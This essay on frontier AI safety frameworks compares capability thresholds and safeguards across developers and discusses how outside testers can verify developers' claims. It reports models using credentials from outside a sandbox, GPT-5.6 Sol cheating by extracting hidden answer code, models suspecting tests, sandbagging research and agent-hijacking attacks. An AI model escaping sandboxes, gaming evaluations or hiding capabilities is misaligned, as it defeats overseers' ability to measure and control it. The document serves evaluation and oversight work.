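Anthropic has two chemical and biological weapons thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2. CB-1 concerns known weapons and people with basic technical backgrounds. CB-2 concerns novel weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model reaches CB-2 if it can replace expertise that only a small number of people have, perhaps a few hundred. With the model's help, a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs could design and use such a weapon without recruiting one of those specialists.

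Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1, released three weeks earlier, and still had several of the weaknesses that had ruled out CB-2 for that model. Anthropic nevertheless released Opus 5.5 with the expanded biological safeguards it already used on two other models. Much of its plan for CB-2 is also to expand the safeguards to more uses, so the finding that Opus 5.5 had not reached CB-2 may have made little difference to ordinary customers.

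Later tests give some idea of how Anthropic makes this judgement. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes results for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, from tests in which teams used it to work on scientific problems. One problem involved bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Most participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. But no report scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

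These results support a distinction between speeding up experts and replacing them, and only replacing them counts towards CB-2. Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but complained that nobody outside the company knows what score would have changed it. Anthropic concedes in its policy that it can't yet specify in much detail which tests it will use to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

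Anthropic also changed the threshold in May 2026. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.8* reports that the earlier wording covered any model that could significantly help threat actors make novel weapons. The new wording covers only models that could replace scarce experts, which he considers a strictly harder threshold to reach. Anthropic says the revision tracks the threat more closely, and it may well do so if a shortage of experts is the main obstacle. But a model that greatly helped threat actors in some other way could have met the old definition and would not meet the new one, even with no change to the model or its safeguards.

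Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research can depend on events inside the company rather than a test of the model. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automation. In July, Anthropic clarified that the second criterion refers to the overall pace. If progress would otherwise have slowed by half and AI tools doubled it, the pace would be unchanged and the model would not have crossed the threshold.

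That clarification matters in a dispute over Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz cites a METR estimate that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3, and argues that the company could not confidently say the model fell short. The estimate is for a more advanced internal model, and faster research is not the same as faster progress overall. Even so, an estimate this close to a factor of two makes it hard to be confident that Mythos 5.2 fell short.

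### Google DeepMind's two tracks

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026) defines its thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, as the levels at which a model could pose severe risks without additional mitigations. Safeguards therefore can't lower a model's rating. Version 3.1 includes an "inherent risk assessment", a term risk managers use for assessing risk before any controls.

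Google DeepMind uses early-warning tests to detect when a model is approaching a critical level. Suppose a score of 70% would indicate the critical level, and models gain at most 15 points between rounds of testing. An alert at 55% would give the company at least one round's notice. If models started to gain 25 points a round, the same alert could come too late. The tests feed into a broader assessment of the model's capabilities and a decision on whether the risk is acceptable (Google DeepMind, 2025). The company also says it applies some protections before a model reaches a critical level.

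When a model reaches a critical capability level, Google DeepMind develops deployment safeguards and writes a safety case, which a governance body must approve before general release. It also recommends a security level for the model's weights, based on RAND's scale.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), version 3.0, recommends security level 2 for a model that gives people with low or medium resources serious help with CBRN weapons, and for one that gives serious help with high-impact cyberattacks. It recommends level 3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI development and level 4 for one that could fully automate an AI research team.

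A model that assists with research is guarded more closely than one that helps people make weapons because its most likely thief is a rival state. Anthropic's recommendations are broadly similar. For CB-1, it asks the industry for precautions against opportunistic theft, close to RAND's level 2. It recommends stronger security for CB-2, where the attacker is a well-resourced team. Neither recommendation offers much protection against a capable thief who publishes the weights for less capable people to use.

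Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework added a stricter standard called Security Level 2+ and, in certain domains, an extra set of levels called Tracked Capability Levels. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, from the newsletter Frontier Risk, describes both additions as improvements but objects that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement, with little outside accountability.

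### Meta's risk levels

In 2025, Meta used an approach much closer to OpenAI's old post-mitigation column. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* had three risk levels: moderate, high and critical. A model was critical if it would uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario and Meta could not mitigate the risk in the planned release setting. In that case, Meta would stop development. It would not release a high-risk model until safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate.

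Safeguards could therefore change the rating, which also determined security. Meta would restrict a high-risk model to a small research team and protect it from theft. If new classifiers then lowered the risk to moderate, the reason for these measures would disappear, even though a thief would get the same weights as before.

The rule made more sense for the open-weight models Meta was publishing at the time, because their refusal training deserved very little credit as a safeguard and nobody needed to steal weights that were already public. It fits less well when a company keeps its weights private and gives customers access through a service.

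Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced that document in April 2026. It starts from the catastrophic outcomes Meta wants to avoid in cybersecurity, chemical and biological threats, and loss of control. Meta says it tested Muse Spark, the first model released under the new framework, both before and after applying safeguards. It therefore had a pre-mitigation result that could have informed how it secured the model, but the release decision depended on the safeguards. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) concludes that the safeguards "reduce catastrophic risks to acceptable levels for release in Meta AI", the company's own assistant. That conclusion applies to one product and would not hold for a stolen copy of the model.

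### xAI's answer rate

xAI went furthest in rating the safeguarded system. xAI (2025) promised quantitative thresholds in its Risk Management Framework of August 2025. AI Lab Watch, in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, quotes the threshold for dangerous capabilities, an "answer rate [of] less than 1 out of 20 on restricted queries". This is a post-mitigation measure, because it records how often the model answers questions that xAI wants it to refuse.

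AI Lab Watch pointed out that xAI didn't say whether the limit applied only to plain questions or also to jailbreaks, and thought the plan would be ineffective either way. xAI itself said its Grok 4 model had strong abilities in biology and chemistry, so the safeguards were the only barrier to customers using those abilities.

The criterion's one advantage is that an outsider who knew the questions could count the answers and check whether xAI had missed its target.

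But an answer rate can't show how dangerous a stolen copy would be. Suppose two models each answer 4% of restricted questions and so meet the limit, but one can offer only textbook information while the other could guide a novice through making a weapon. If a thief retrained both to answer everything, the second would be far more dangerous. A third model that answered every question but got nearly all of them wrong would fail xAI's test, although stealing it would give a weapon-maker almost nothing. A developer that used the answer rate to decide how well to protect its weights would therefore protect the third model more closely than the second.

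xAI did address theft in the 2025 framework, but not through this number. It claimed to have enough security to stop a motivated attacker who doesn't work for a state. Unlike OpenAI's list of practices, that claim names the attacker. But xAI didn't tie the claim to any capability level, so nothing required its security to improve as Grok did.

xAI replaced that framework in December 2025 and published a further version on 30 June 2026. In the current text, xAI (2026) divides model behaviour into abuse potential, such as vulnerability to jailbreaks; concerning propensities, such as a tendency to deceive users; and dual-use capabilities, such as skill at hacking. This at least separates what a model can do from how easily people can misuse it. An answer rate measures abuse potential, while the security of the weights should depend on dual-use capabilities.

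### Rating capability or net risk

A developer that rates capability alone ignores its safeguards. A developer that rates net risk gives itself credit for them. Write H for the harm a model could enable if nothing held it back, and f for the share of that harm that gets past the safeguards. Net risk is then

R = H × f

Suppose one model has H = 1 and f = 10%, and another has H = 100 and f = 0.1%. Both have a net risk of 0.1, so they would get the same net-risk rating. But if someone steals the weights and removes the safeguards, f becomes 1 for both, and the second model is a hundred times as harmful as the first. The second model's rating also depends on an estimate of f that is very hard to get right. If f is actually 1% rather than 0.1%, the model's net risk is ten times what the developer thought.

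A rating that counts safeguards can also be wrong because the safeguards weren't on. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were off for 11 months of contractor chats. Anthropic disclosed this in its August Risk Report and downgraded a verdict it had given in February. The lapse may have done no harm, since the contractors were a much smaller group than the public. It could only affect conclusions that relied on the classifiers, as the models' capabilities were the same throughout.

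Capability ratings also change less than net-risk ratings when a developer adjusts its safeguards, as developers often do. Anthropic sells the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2, which is widely available, and as Mythos 5.2, which has looser safeguards and is mainly for vetted customers. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing than Fable 5.1, though Anthropic says its safeguards are just as robust. Under a net-risk system, the two products would need separate ratings even though their shared weights need the same protection, and Anthropic would have to reconsider Fable's rating whenever it adjusted a classifier.

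A capability rating is a poor measure of the risk people face. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 have the same rating, but Fable 5.2 blocks most biology research tasks, while vetted scientists can use Mythos 5.2 for them. Someone deciding whether the public should have access to a model needs to know about that difference.

A capability rating also doesn't show how a model tends to behave. Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and gave them more than 1,800 tasks, most of which they could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of cases, and Mythos 5.2 did so in only 3.1%, although Anthropic calls the newer model its most capable for cybersecurity engineering. A rating based only on ability would have shown the danger rising. The improvement is probably real, but Help Net Security also reports that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 suspected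 they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model did, which makes their behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

Rating net risk also gives developers a reason to build good safeguards, because better safeguards earn a lower rating. But the developer usually estimates f itself, and a low estimate lets it release the model. Capability ratings are also open to pressure, as the dispute over the CB-2 wording shows. However, a developer that understates a capability may later have to explain why its customers can do something it said was impossible, while an overestimate of a safeguard may go unnoticed until someone gets past it.

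A developer can base security measures on a model's capability and still count safeguards when deciding on release, provided it keeps the two judgements separate, as Anthropic and Google DeepMind do. Meta's 2025 rule was flawed because it used a single rating for both decisions and allowed safeguards to lower that rating.

| Developer and current text | What it measures against the threshold | What the threshold triggers | Can safeguards lower the rating? |
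|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | What people could do with the model; for AI research, also the pace of progress | Planned safeguards and security controls; residual risk goes into a separate report | No |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Capability without additional mitigations | A recommended security level, and a safety case before general release | No |
| Meta, April 2026 | Muse Spark tested both with and without safeguards | Release if the remaining risk is acceptable | Yes under the 2025 rule; in 2026 they counted towards Muse Spark's release |
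| xAI, June 2026 | Abuse potential, propensities and dual-use capabilities; in August 2025, the answer rate on restricted questions | In August 2025, deployment if the rate was below 1 in 20 | Yes, under the August 2025 answer rate |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Capability of a version that almost never refuses | Security controls at High, plus safeguards before release in biology and cybersecurity | No |

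## Which result an outside tester must be able to verify

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI rate what a model can do separately from how well its safeguards work, and they make separate claims about how they guard the model's weights. An outside tester, meaning a body independent of the developer that tests its models or reviews its tests, first has to identify which claim is in question, because evidence that would settle one may be irrelevant to another.

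### From the claim to the evidence

Suppose a developer announces that its new model is below the company's threshold for biological weapons. The claim is about what the model could do without safeguards, so only the pre-mitigation score bears on it. A tester can't verify the claim by finding that the product, with its safeguards on, refuses every question about pathogens.

If the developer says instead that the model has crossed the threshold but has good enough safeguards for release, the model's ability is no longer in dispute, and the tester has to attack the safeguards. The tester still needs a version of the model without safeguards as a baseline. Suppose a jailbreak gets the model to attempt 40 questions it had refused, and it answers six correctly. If the version without safeguards answers 30 of the same 40 correctly, the attacker has recovered only a fifth of the model's ability,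 perhaps because the jailbreak garbled its reasoning. If that version answers only seven correctly, the attacker has recovered nearly all of the model's ability. The low score then reflects a weak model rather than strong safeguards, and the same safeguards could be dangerously inadequate on next year's model.

Neither score can show that the weights are safe from theft. The pre-mitigation score indicates how strong the security should be, but two companies could hold identical models and protect them very differently. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes information security in the audits it proposes. It argues that even rigorous tests of a model cannot verify all of a company's safety and security claims, because risk also comes from the company's computing hardware and the way it makes decisions. A security auditor needs to inspect systems and records,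 interview staff and try to break in, but may not need to prompt the model.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) proposes three access levels for checks on the model itself. At AL1, testers can only send prompts and read answers (black-box access), and they get minimal information about the model. At AL2, they also get limited access to the model's internals, can fine-tune it on their own data, and receive substantial information about it. At AL3, they get full access to the internals and comprehensive information.

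Charnock and colleagues count access to a helpful-only model, or to one with its classifiers switched off, as black-box if testers can only query it. "Black-box" describes only how much testers can see inside a model, so a statement that a tester had black-box access does not establish whether the safeguards were on.

| Developer's claim | Evidence that could check it | Access the check requires |
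|---|---|---|
| The model is below a capability threshold | The pre-mitigation score, and a review of how the developer obtained it | A version that does not refuse, with classifiers off (possible at AL1); fine-tuning and a description of the developer's methods (AL2); its full reports and transcripts (AL3) |
| The model has crossed the threshold, but its safeguards are sufficient | Attempts to defeat the safeguards, compared with a baseline without them | The system as customers will get it, plus a version without safeguards; the classifiers' responses and error rates (AL2) |
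| The weights are safe from a named attacker | A security audit | Systems, records and staff, and permission to attempt a break-in; the access levels do not cover this |

### What a tester with only the product can know

Suppose a tester with the same access as a customer asks a released model 100 questions. The model answers 12 correctly and 3 incorrectly, and refuses the other 85. The developer says the model would score below its 50% threshold if it refused nothing, and the tester wants to check this.

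If the model would have got every refused question wrong, its unrefused score is 12%. If it would have got every one right, the score is 97%. Nothing in the data favours one figure over the other, or over anything in between. In general, if a model answers c of n questions correctly and refuses r of them,

c ÷ n ≤ unrefused score ≤ (c + r) ÷ n

The range is as wide as the refusal rate, which is 85 points here. To reach the threshold, the model would have to be capable of correctly answering 38 of the 85 questions it refused, and a tester with only product access can't tell whether it is.

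The tester could still publish a single number by choosing how to count refusals, and that choice would decide the verdict.

| How the tester counts refusals | Score | At or above 50%? |
|---|---|---|
| As wrong answers | 12% | No |
| Left out of the calculation | 80% | Yes |
| As correct answers | 97% | Yes |

Leaving refusals out of the score is fair only if the 15 questions the model answered are typical of all 100. They probably aren't, because safety training teaches a model to refuse the most dangerous questions, which may also be the hardest.

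Asking more questions doesn't narrow the range either. With 10,000 questions and the same proportions, the tester would only know the 12% and 97% limits more precisely. The limits also assume that the three wrong answers were honest attempts. If the model sometimes refuses by giving a deliberately vague answer, the upper limit rises to 100%. According to Charnock and colleagues, access to the model's reasoning can help testers distinguish a refusal from a genuine failure.

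Like refusals, infrastructure failures and tests meant to block automated users can stop an AI agent for reasons unrelated to the ability being measured (*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, 2026). A person can clear such obstacles by hand over a few tasks, but not over hundreds.

A tester who finds a jailbreak can do a little better. Suppose the jailbreak gets the model to attempt 60 of the 85 refused questions, and the model gets 25 of them right. The unrefused score must then be at least 37%. Getting the remaining 25 questions right would raise it to 62%, but that isn't a reliable upper limit, because jailbreaks often make a model's answers worse, and some of the 35 wrong answers might have been right without one.

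The other way to avoid refusals is to ask questions too innocuous to trigger them. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) did this with four models from 2024 in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*. They couldn't get versions without safeguards, so they used about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions from WMDP, which the models almost never refused. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests, kept the 39 that a safety classifier judged unsafe, and measured how often each model complied.

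| Model | Accuracy on the chemistry questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

On compliance alone, the last three models look the same. If 60% accuracy were the level of concern, though, o1 would be above it and the other two below. Bowen and colleagues conclude that, in that case, OpenAI should concentrate on securing o1's weights, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro might be safe even if their weights were published. They present this as an illustration, not a safety assessment. The sample is also small, since 10–15% of 39 requests is only about four to six. The method also depends on finding harmless questions that track the dangerous ability. Finding them is feasible for textbook chemistry but much harder for guiding someone through a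 laboratory procedure or attacking a real network.

### The case for checking the pre-mitigation score

An outside tester with time to verify only one result should usually choose the pre-mitigation score. The argument for this has four premises, and some are less certain than others.

In frameworks that rate capability separately from safeguards, the pre-mitigation score decides which duties apply. If OpenAI wrongly rates a model below High in biology, it doesn't have to apply the security controls or safeguards that a High rating would trigger. Such an error can remove the requirement for all the safeguards, whereas misjudging one safeguard leaves the others in place.

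The public cannot see whether a developer is meeting some of those duties. Once a model is on sale, thousands of people try to jailbreak it and many publish what they find, which roughly tests the claim about safeguards even if the developer didn't invite testing. But customers can't see how many employees are able to copy the weights. If a low rating leads a company to protect the weights poorly, the public may not find out until someone steals them.

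Developers gain from a low rating because it spares them the cost and delay of stricter controls. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adds that developers have strong incentives to limit auditors' access unless the law requires it. It cites Google's 2021 lobbying on the EU's AI Act, in which the company claimed there would always be better ways to verify a system than access to its source code. The premise that developers gain from a low rating needs the most qualification, because they don't always favor one. OpenAI and Anthropic have both classified models as over a threshold because they couldn't rule out that the models had crossed it, and a company selling security tools may want customers to know how capable its model is. But an incentive doesn't have to prevail every time to justify a check, just as financial auditors examine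 honest companies too.

The last premise is that refusals hide ability, as the range from 12% to 97% shows. It is the best supported of the four. If a developer understates what its model can do, its customers may never find out, because the product refuses to answer the questions that would reveal the error.

Several researchers have argued for parts of this case. Bowen and colleagues want developers to report both scores, but for independent checks they recommend giving government agencies access to the version without safeguards. Casper and colleagues object that black-box access prevents auditors from studying a system's filters separately from the model inside, and they recommend fine-tuning to search for dormant abilities. Charnock and colleagues warn that the safeguards on a released model can obscure its maximum capability. When METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's work on gpt-oss, it asked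 the company to say which failures came from refusals and which from a lack of ability. AISI's tests with large token budgets show how far a score can fall short of a model's capability even when the model isn't refusing.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to verify a developer's safety and security claims generally, not just one score. Their main reason is close to the third premise, that outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework". The four premises are consistent with a broader audit and only establish where to begin when time or access is short.

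### The system that users meet

Almost everyone who uses a hosted model will use only the version with safeguards. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the results of black-box audits reflect how a system behaves in practice, which is an advantage over tests of a version that nobody can buy. Sharing the version without safeguards is also dangerous. Charnock and colleagues note that a malicious evaluator could use it to help with a cyberattack, and Bowen and colleagues acknowledge that creating one for testing may add to a company's security risks. On this view, a tester should examine the product people will use, and the developer should not give outsiders access to the version without safeguards.

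A related argument is that a developer needs only one good reason to think a release is safe. If the safeguards reliably stop misuse, the underlying model's capability doesn't matter. Bowen and colleagues reply that testing should also inform longer-term strategy, such as planning for the worst case. A more direct reply is that even reliable refusals don't show how well the developer should guard the weights.

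The objection is right that a tester who wants to know whether a release is safe must test the release, but it doesn't follow that this is the only test worth doing. A black-box audit shows how the product behaves only on the prompts the auditor tried, and an attacker will try others. There may also be more than one product. Results from Astra's default version, for example, are a poor guide to what Daybreak Blue customers could do.

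Sharing an unsafeguarded model carries a real but manageable risk. A tester can query the model on the developer's servers without receiving a copy, or work at the developer's offices. Casper and colleagues compare on-site testing with nuclear safeguards, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors who visit facilities.

### Outsiders who find less than the developer did

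Outside testers may be worse at elicitation than the developer, which trained the model, has worked with it for months and owns the computers. Suppose the developer's staff get a score of 48% from the model and an outside team with two weeks gets 40%. The outside result adds nothing to what the developer already knew, yet a press release could present it as independent confirmation that the model is below 50%. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR similarly asked readers not to regard its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as audits, partly because it had lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation.

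The gap can be especially large when elicitation requires training. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that the company asked outsiders to review its gpt-oss fine-tuning study rather than repeat it, because few organisations outside the major developers have the infrastructure and expertise to do the training. That reasoning is correct for an experiment with a seven-figure computing budget, though it also suits a company that would rather not hand over its models.

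Still, outsiders sometimes find much more than the original testers. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test called CyberSecEval 2, in which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common kind of memory flaw. Project Naptime then gave the same model a new scaffold, without retraining it, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when allowed several.

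The sensible response to the objection is to let the outside team's score replace the developer's only if it is higher. A lower score confirms the developer's result only to the extent that the outside team had a realistic chance of beating it.

### Developers that concede the threshold

Testing for a capability also seems pointless when the developer has already admitted that the model has it. An outside team that spent a month proving that Astra is Critical in cybersecurity would only confirm what OpenAI had announced. As models improve, developers will concede that they have crossed more thresholds, and testers' time might be better spent on safeguards and security.

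This is right for Astra's cyber abilities. There is no higher level that OpenAI could claim Astra hasn't reached, so the open questions are whether the safeguards work and whether the weights are secure. But a developer that concedes its model has reached one threshold usually still claims the model is below another. OpenAI places Astra below Critical in biology and below High in AI self-improvement, and Anthropic places Claude Opus 5.5 below CB-2. These are the claims for which a pre-mitigation test could change the developer's duties.

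A developer's concession that a model has crossed a threshold also doesn't show how far over it the model is. Safeguards that suffice for a model just above High in biology may not suffice for one that is nearly Critical, so testers need the pre-mitigation result to judge them. Within a given category, a tester can prioritize findings that would impose a new duty. A single good result might do so if the developer says the model is just short of a level, but no capability finding would if the developer has already conceded the top level.

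### Refuting a claim and establishing it

A measured score is only a lower bound on a model's capability, so one successful elicitation method refutes the claim that the model is below a threshold, but even a hundred unsuccessful ones can't establish it. Barnett and Thiergart, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think more thorough testing can't remove this limit as long as testers rely on observed behaviour. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) calls the point commonplace and connects it with the more general result that a judge comparing perceptions can certify that two differ but not that they are the same.

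If a threshold describes something a tester can observe directly, such as a working attack on a hardened system, one example is enough to refute the claim that a model falls below it. In biology, testers have only proxies. If a tester shows that a model scores above an indicative threshold, the developer can reply that the questions measured general microbiology. The test then refutes the developer's claim about the score but only casts doubt on its claim about the capability.

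Nor is a failed attempt worthless. Let p be the probability, before the outside test, that the model is really over the threshold, and let d be the chance that the test would reveal it if so. If the test never gives a false alarm, then after a negative result

probability that the model is over the threshold = p(1 − d) ÷ (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

Suppose p is 20% and a test finds nothing. If the test is weak, with a d of 30%, the probability falls only to about 15%. If it is strong, with a d of 90%, the probability falls to about 2%. A test on a product that refuses every question has a d of zero, so the probability stays at 20% however many questions the tester asks. How much a null result lowers the probability therefore depends almost entirely on d, which the score doesn't include.

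Testers' access has a large effect on d. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues tried to recover abilities that had been deliberately hidden in models. Many methods worked on multiple-choice questions about weapons of mass destruction, especially in combination. But on open-ended programming tasks, only further training revealed what the best-hidden models could do, either by removing refusals or by fine-tuning on the task. A tester who could only prompt those models would have concluded that they lacked the ability.

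A failed attempt can support an upper limit if the testers have tried every method the adversary could use, because the adversary's best score, C, then cannot be larger than the testers' best score, M. For human attackers, Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* treats the question as largely a comparison of the testers' labour and skill with the attackers'. Barnett and Thiergart accept that testers could in principle outperform amateurs, particularly if they have a model without safety training or can fine-tune the model, but doubt that testers could match a state. They also think the tests of 2024 fell well short of this standard.

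A team of experts with a helpful-only model, good tools and several months could give reasonable support to the claim that a novice using the product can't get dangerous help. But that support depends on the experts having had means that the novice lacks, and a thief who copies or publishes the weights may remove that advantage. The strength of the evidence that a model is below a threshold for ordinary users therefore depends on how secure its weights are.

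Looking inside the model might eventually provide evidence that a capability is absent without testers having to try every prompt. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that behavioural tests can show that a capability is present and are often adequate for showing narrow limits on ability. They argue that these tests can't show that catastrophic capability stays within bounds or that a model has no hidden objectives, because a model that conceals something during a test produces the same record as one with nothing to conceal. They cite an experiment in which simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity caught 95–99% of strategically deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones.

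A detector like that could help with sandbagging by showing that the model was trying, but it would not show that the testers had found the best method. Seth and Sankarapu concede that research on models' internals is not mature enough to close the gap on its own.

### Reviewing how the developer tested

Because d depends on the quality of the elicitation, a tester who can't match the developer's resources can still help by checking how hard the developer tried. METR's review of the gpt-oss study is the best example. OpenAI gave METR a draft of the study, a description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts from tests of an earlier fine-tuned model. METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI reported adopting nine, and METR judged that the company had at least partly addressed all six urgent ones.

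Some of these changes affected the result directly. OpenAI's o3 had beaten the expert baseline on every biology test but one of the four, ProtocolQA, which covers laboratory protocols. METR therefore thought this test could determine whether a model counted as High. It asked OpenAI to check the test and to fine-tune gpt-oss on material more like it. OpenAI added the protocols with deliberate errors to the training data. It also corrected an earlier version of the test that had made models look too capable, and reran all the models. A review can thus find errors that overstate or understate capability, whereas a second team using the same faulty test would have reproduced the fault.

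METR had less success with the threshold. When it asked what results would make a model High, OpenAI answered that it judged the evidence as a whole. OpenAI later said that it had set thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. Without knowing the thresholds, a reviewer can judge whether a measurement is sound, but not whether the model falls below them. OpenAI has since published indicative thresholds alongside Astra's biology results, which partly solves this problem. METR suggests that a developer that can't keep its thresholds fixed should share the updated ones with the public or outside reviewers before running the tests.

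A reviewer can also check a score without running any tests, by reading transcripts of the tasks the model failed. METR (2024) recommends that evaluators begin with basic elicitation, examine the remaining failures, and treat failures differently if a little more work would probably fix them. Suppose a model completes 41 of 100 tasks and the threshold is 50. If the transcripts show that a broken tool caused 12 of the 59 failures, the model might complete as many as 53 tasks once the tool is fixed, so the developer can't rely on the original score to show that the model is below the threshold.

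A review of methods can miss errors that emerge only when someone runs the tests, according to *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the main developers. The report recommends repeating tests whose results are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one developer's framework for leaving outside input on its test protocols optional, and argues that outsiders should validate the protocols rather than just comment on them.

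A reviewer also has to trust that the documents are genuine and complete. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. They can rule out significant deception only at the highest level, which Brundage and colleagues say is not yet feasible. Interviews and internal papers can help. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it read the unredacted text and a draft critique by one of Anthropic's teams, and questioned key employees.

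Rerunning a small random sample of tests takes little extra work and helps detect false reports. If a developer had misreported 10% of its results on a long list of tasks, a reviewer who reran 30 of them at random would have about a 96% chance of picking at least one of the false ones. Models don't give the same answer every time, so one mismatch would prove little, and the reviewer would have to run the suspicious tasks several times. Reruns would not reveal weak elicitation if the developer had reported its results honestly, so the reviewer would still have to read the methods.

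Even a sound review describes the model only as people could use it at the time. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings state their assumptions and lapse once they no longer hold. For a finding that a model is below a threshold, the assumptions would include the scaffold, the token budget, whether testers could fine-tune the model, and who had access to the weights. GPT-4 Turbo's 5% was an accurate record of what the first testers achieved, but it stopped being a useful guide to the model's ability once someone built a better scaffold.

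## What access outside testers are given and what the rules require

An outside tester's access limits how informative the results can be, and developers mostly decide that access themselves. The table below lists the forms of access roughly in order of depth. It also shows which safeguards are on, because the scale that Charnock and colleagues propose doesn't include this. Testers can combine visible reasoning with any of the other forms.

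| Form of access | What a tester can check | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | Whether the safeguards stop the attacks the tester tries | What the model could do if it stopped refusing |
| The model with classifiers off | Ability on tasks the model is willing to attempt | Ability on tasks the model itself refuses |
| A helpful-only model | Ability on tasks the public version would refuse | What further training could add |
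| Fine-tuning | What an attacker who could retrain the model would get | Whether a better-funded attacker would get more |
| Visible reasoning | Whether the model refused, gave up or suspected a test | Reasoning that the model doesn't write down |
| Internal results and records | How hard the developer tried, and whether it reported everything | Faults that appear only when someone reruns the tests |

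### What testers have received

Outside testers can find serious faults even with only product access. In 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the security of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two new security flaws, which could have let an attacker control the systems the agent was using and pose as its user on other websites. CAISI first thought that OpenAI's defences made the flaws useless, but it then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the full attack worked about half the time.

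A product test has to use the configuration customers will get, but testers don't always receive it in time. OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards and that its own red-teaming campaigns had confirmed the fix. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI could not properly test the final configuration, which left the public with only OpenAI's word that the fix worked.

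With the classifiers off, outsiders can measure ability more directly. AISI did this with Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the models started with a network connection but no login details, and had to take control of the research department's Windows systems. GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version of GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 12 runs, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, at a median cost of $429, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

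That is a pre-mitigation score from someone other than the developer. Eleven successes in eleven runs make a true success rate below about 76% unlikely. The result is consistent with OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra but doesn't confirm it, because the network was small and had no human defenders, and a configuration error gave the models more access than AISI intended. AISI published the result three months after Astra's release.

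Deeper access doesn't guarantee a usable capability estimate. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, METR (2026) had access to the final model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning. It tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled human when the model completes it half the time. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate was 11.3 hours when it counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours when it discarded those attempts.

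METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement, based on the general trend in AI progress and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion is probably right, since GPT-5.6 Sol would have had to be far ahead of other models to reach that level. But it is not an independent measurement, because OpenAI supplied some of the evidence used to assess its own claim.

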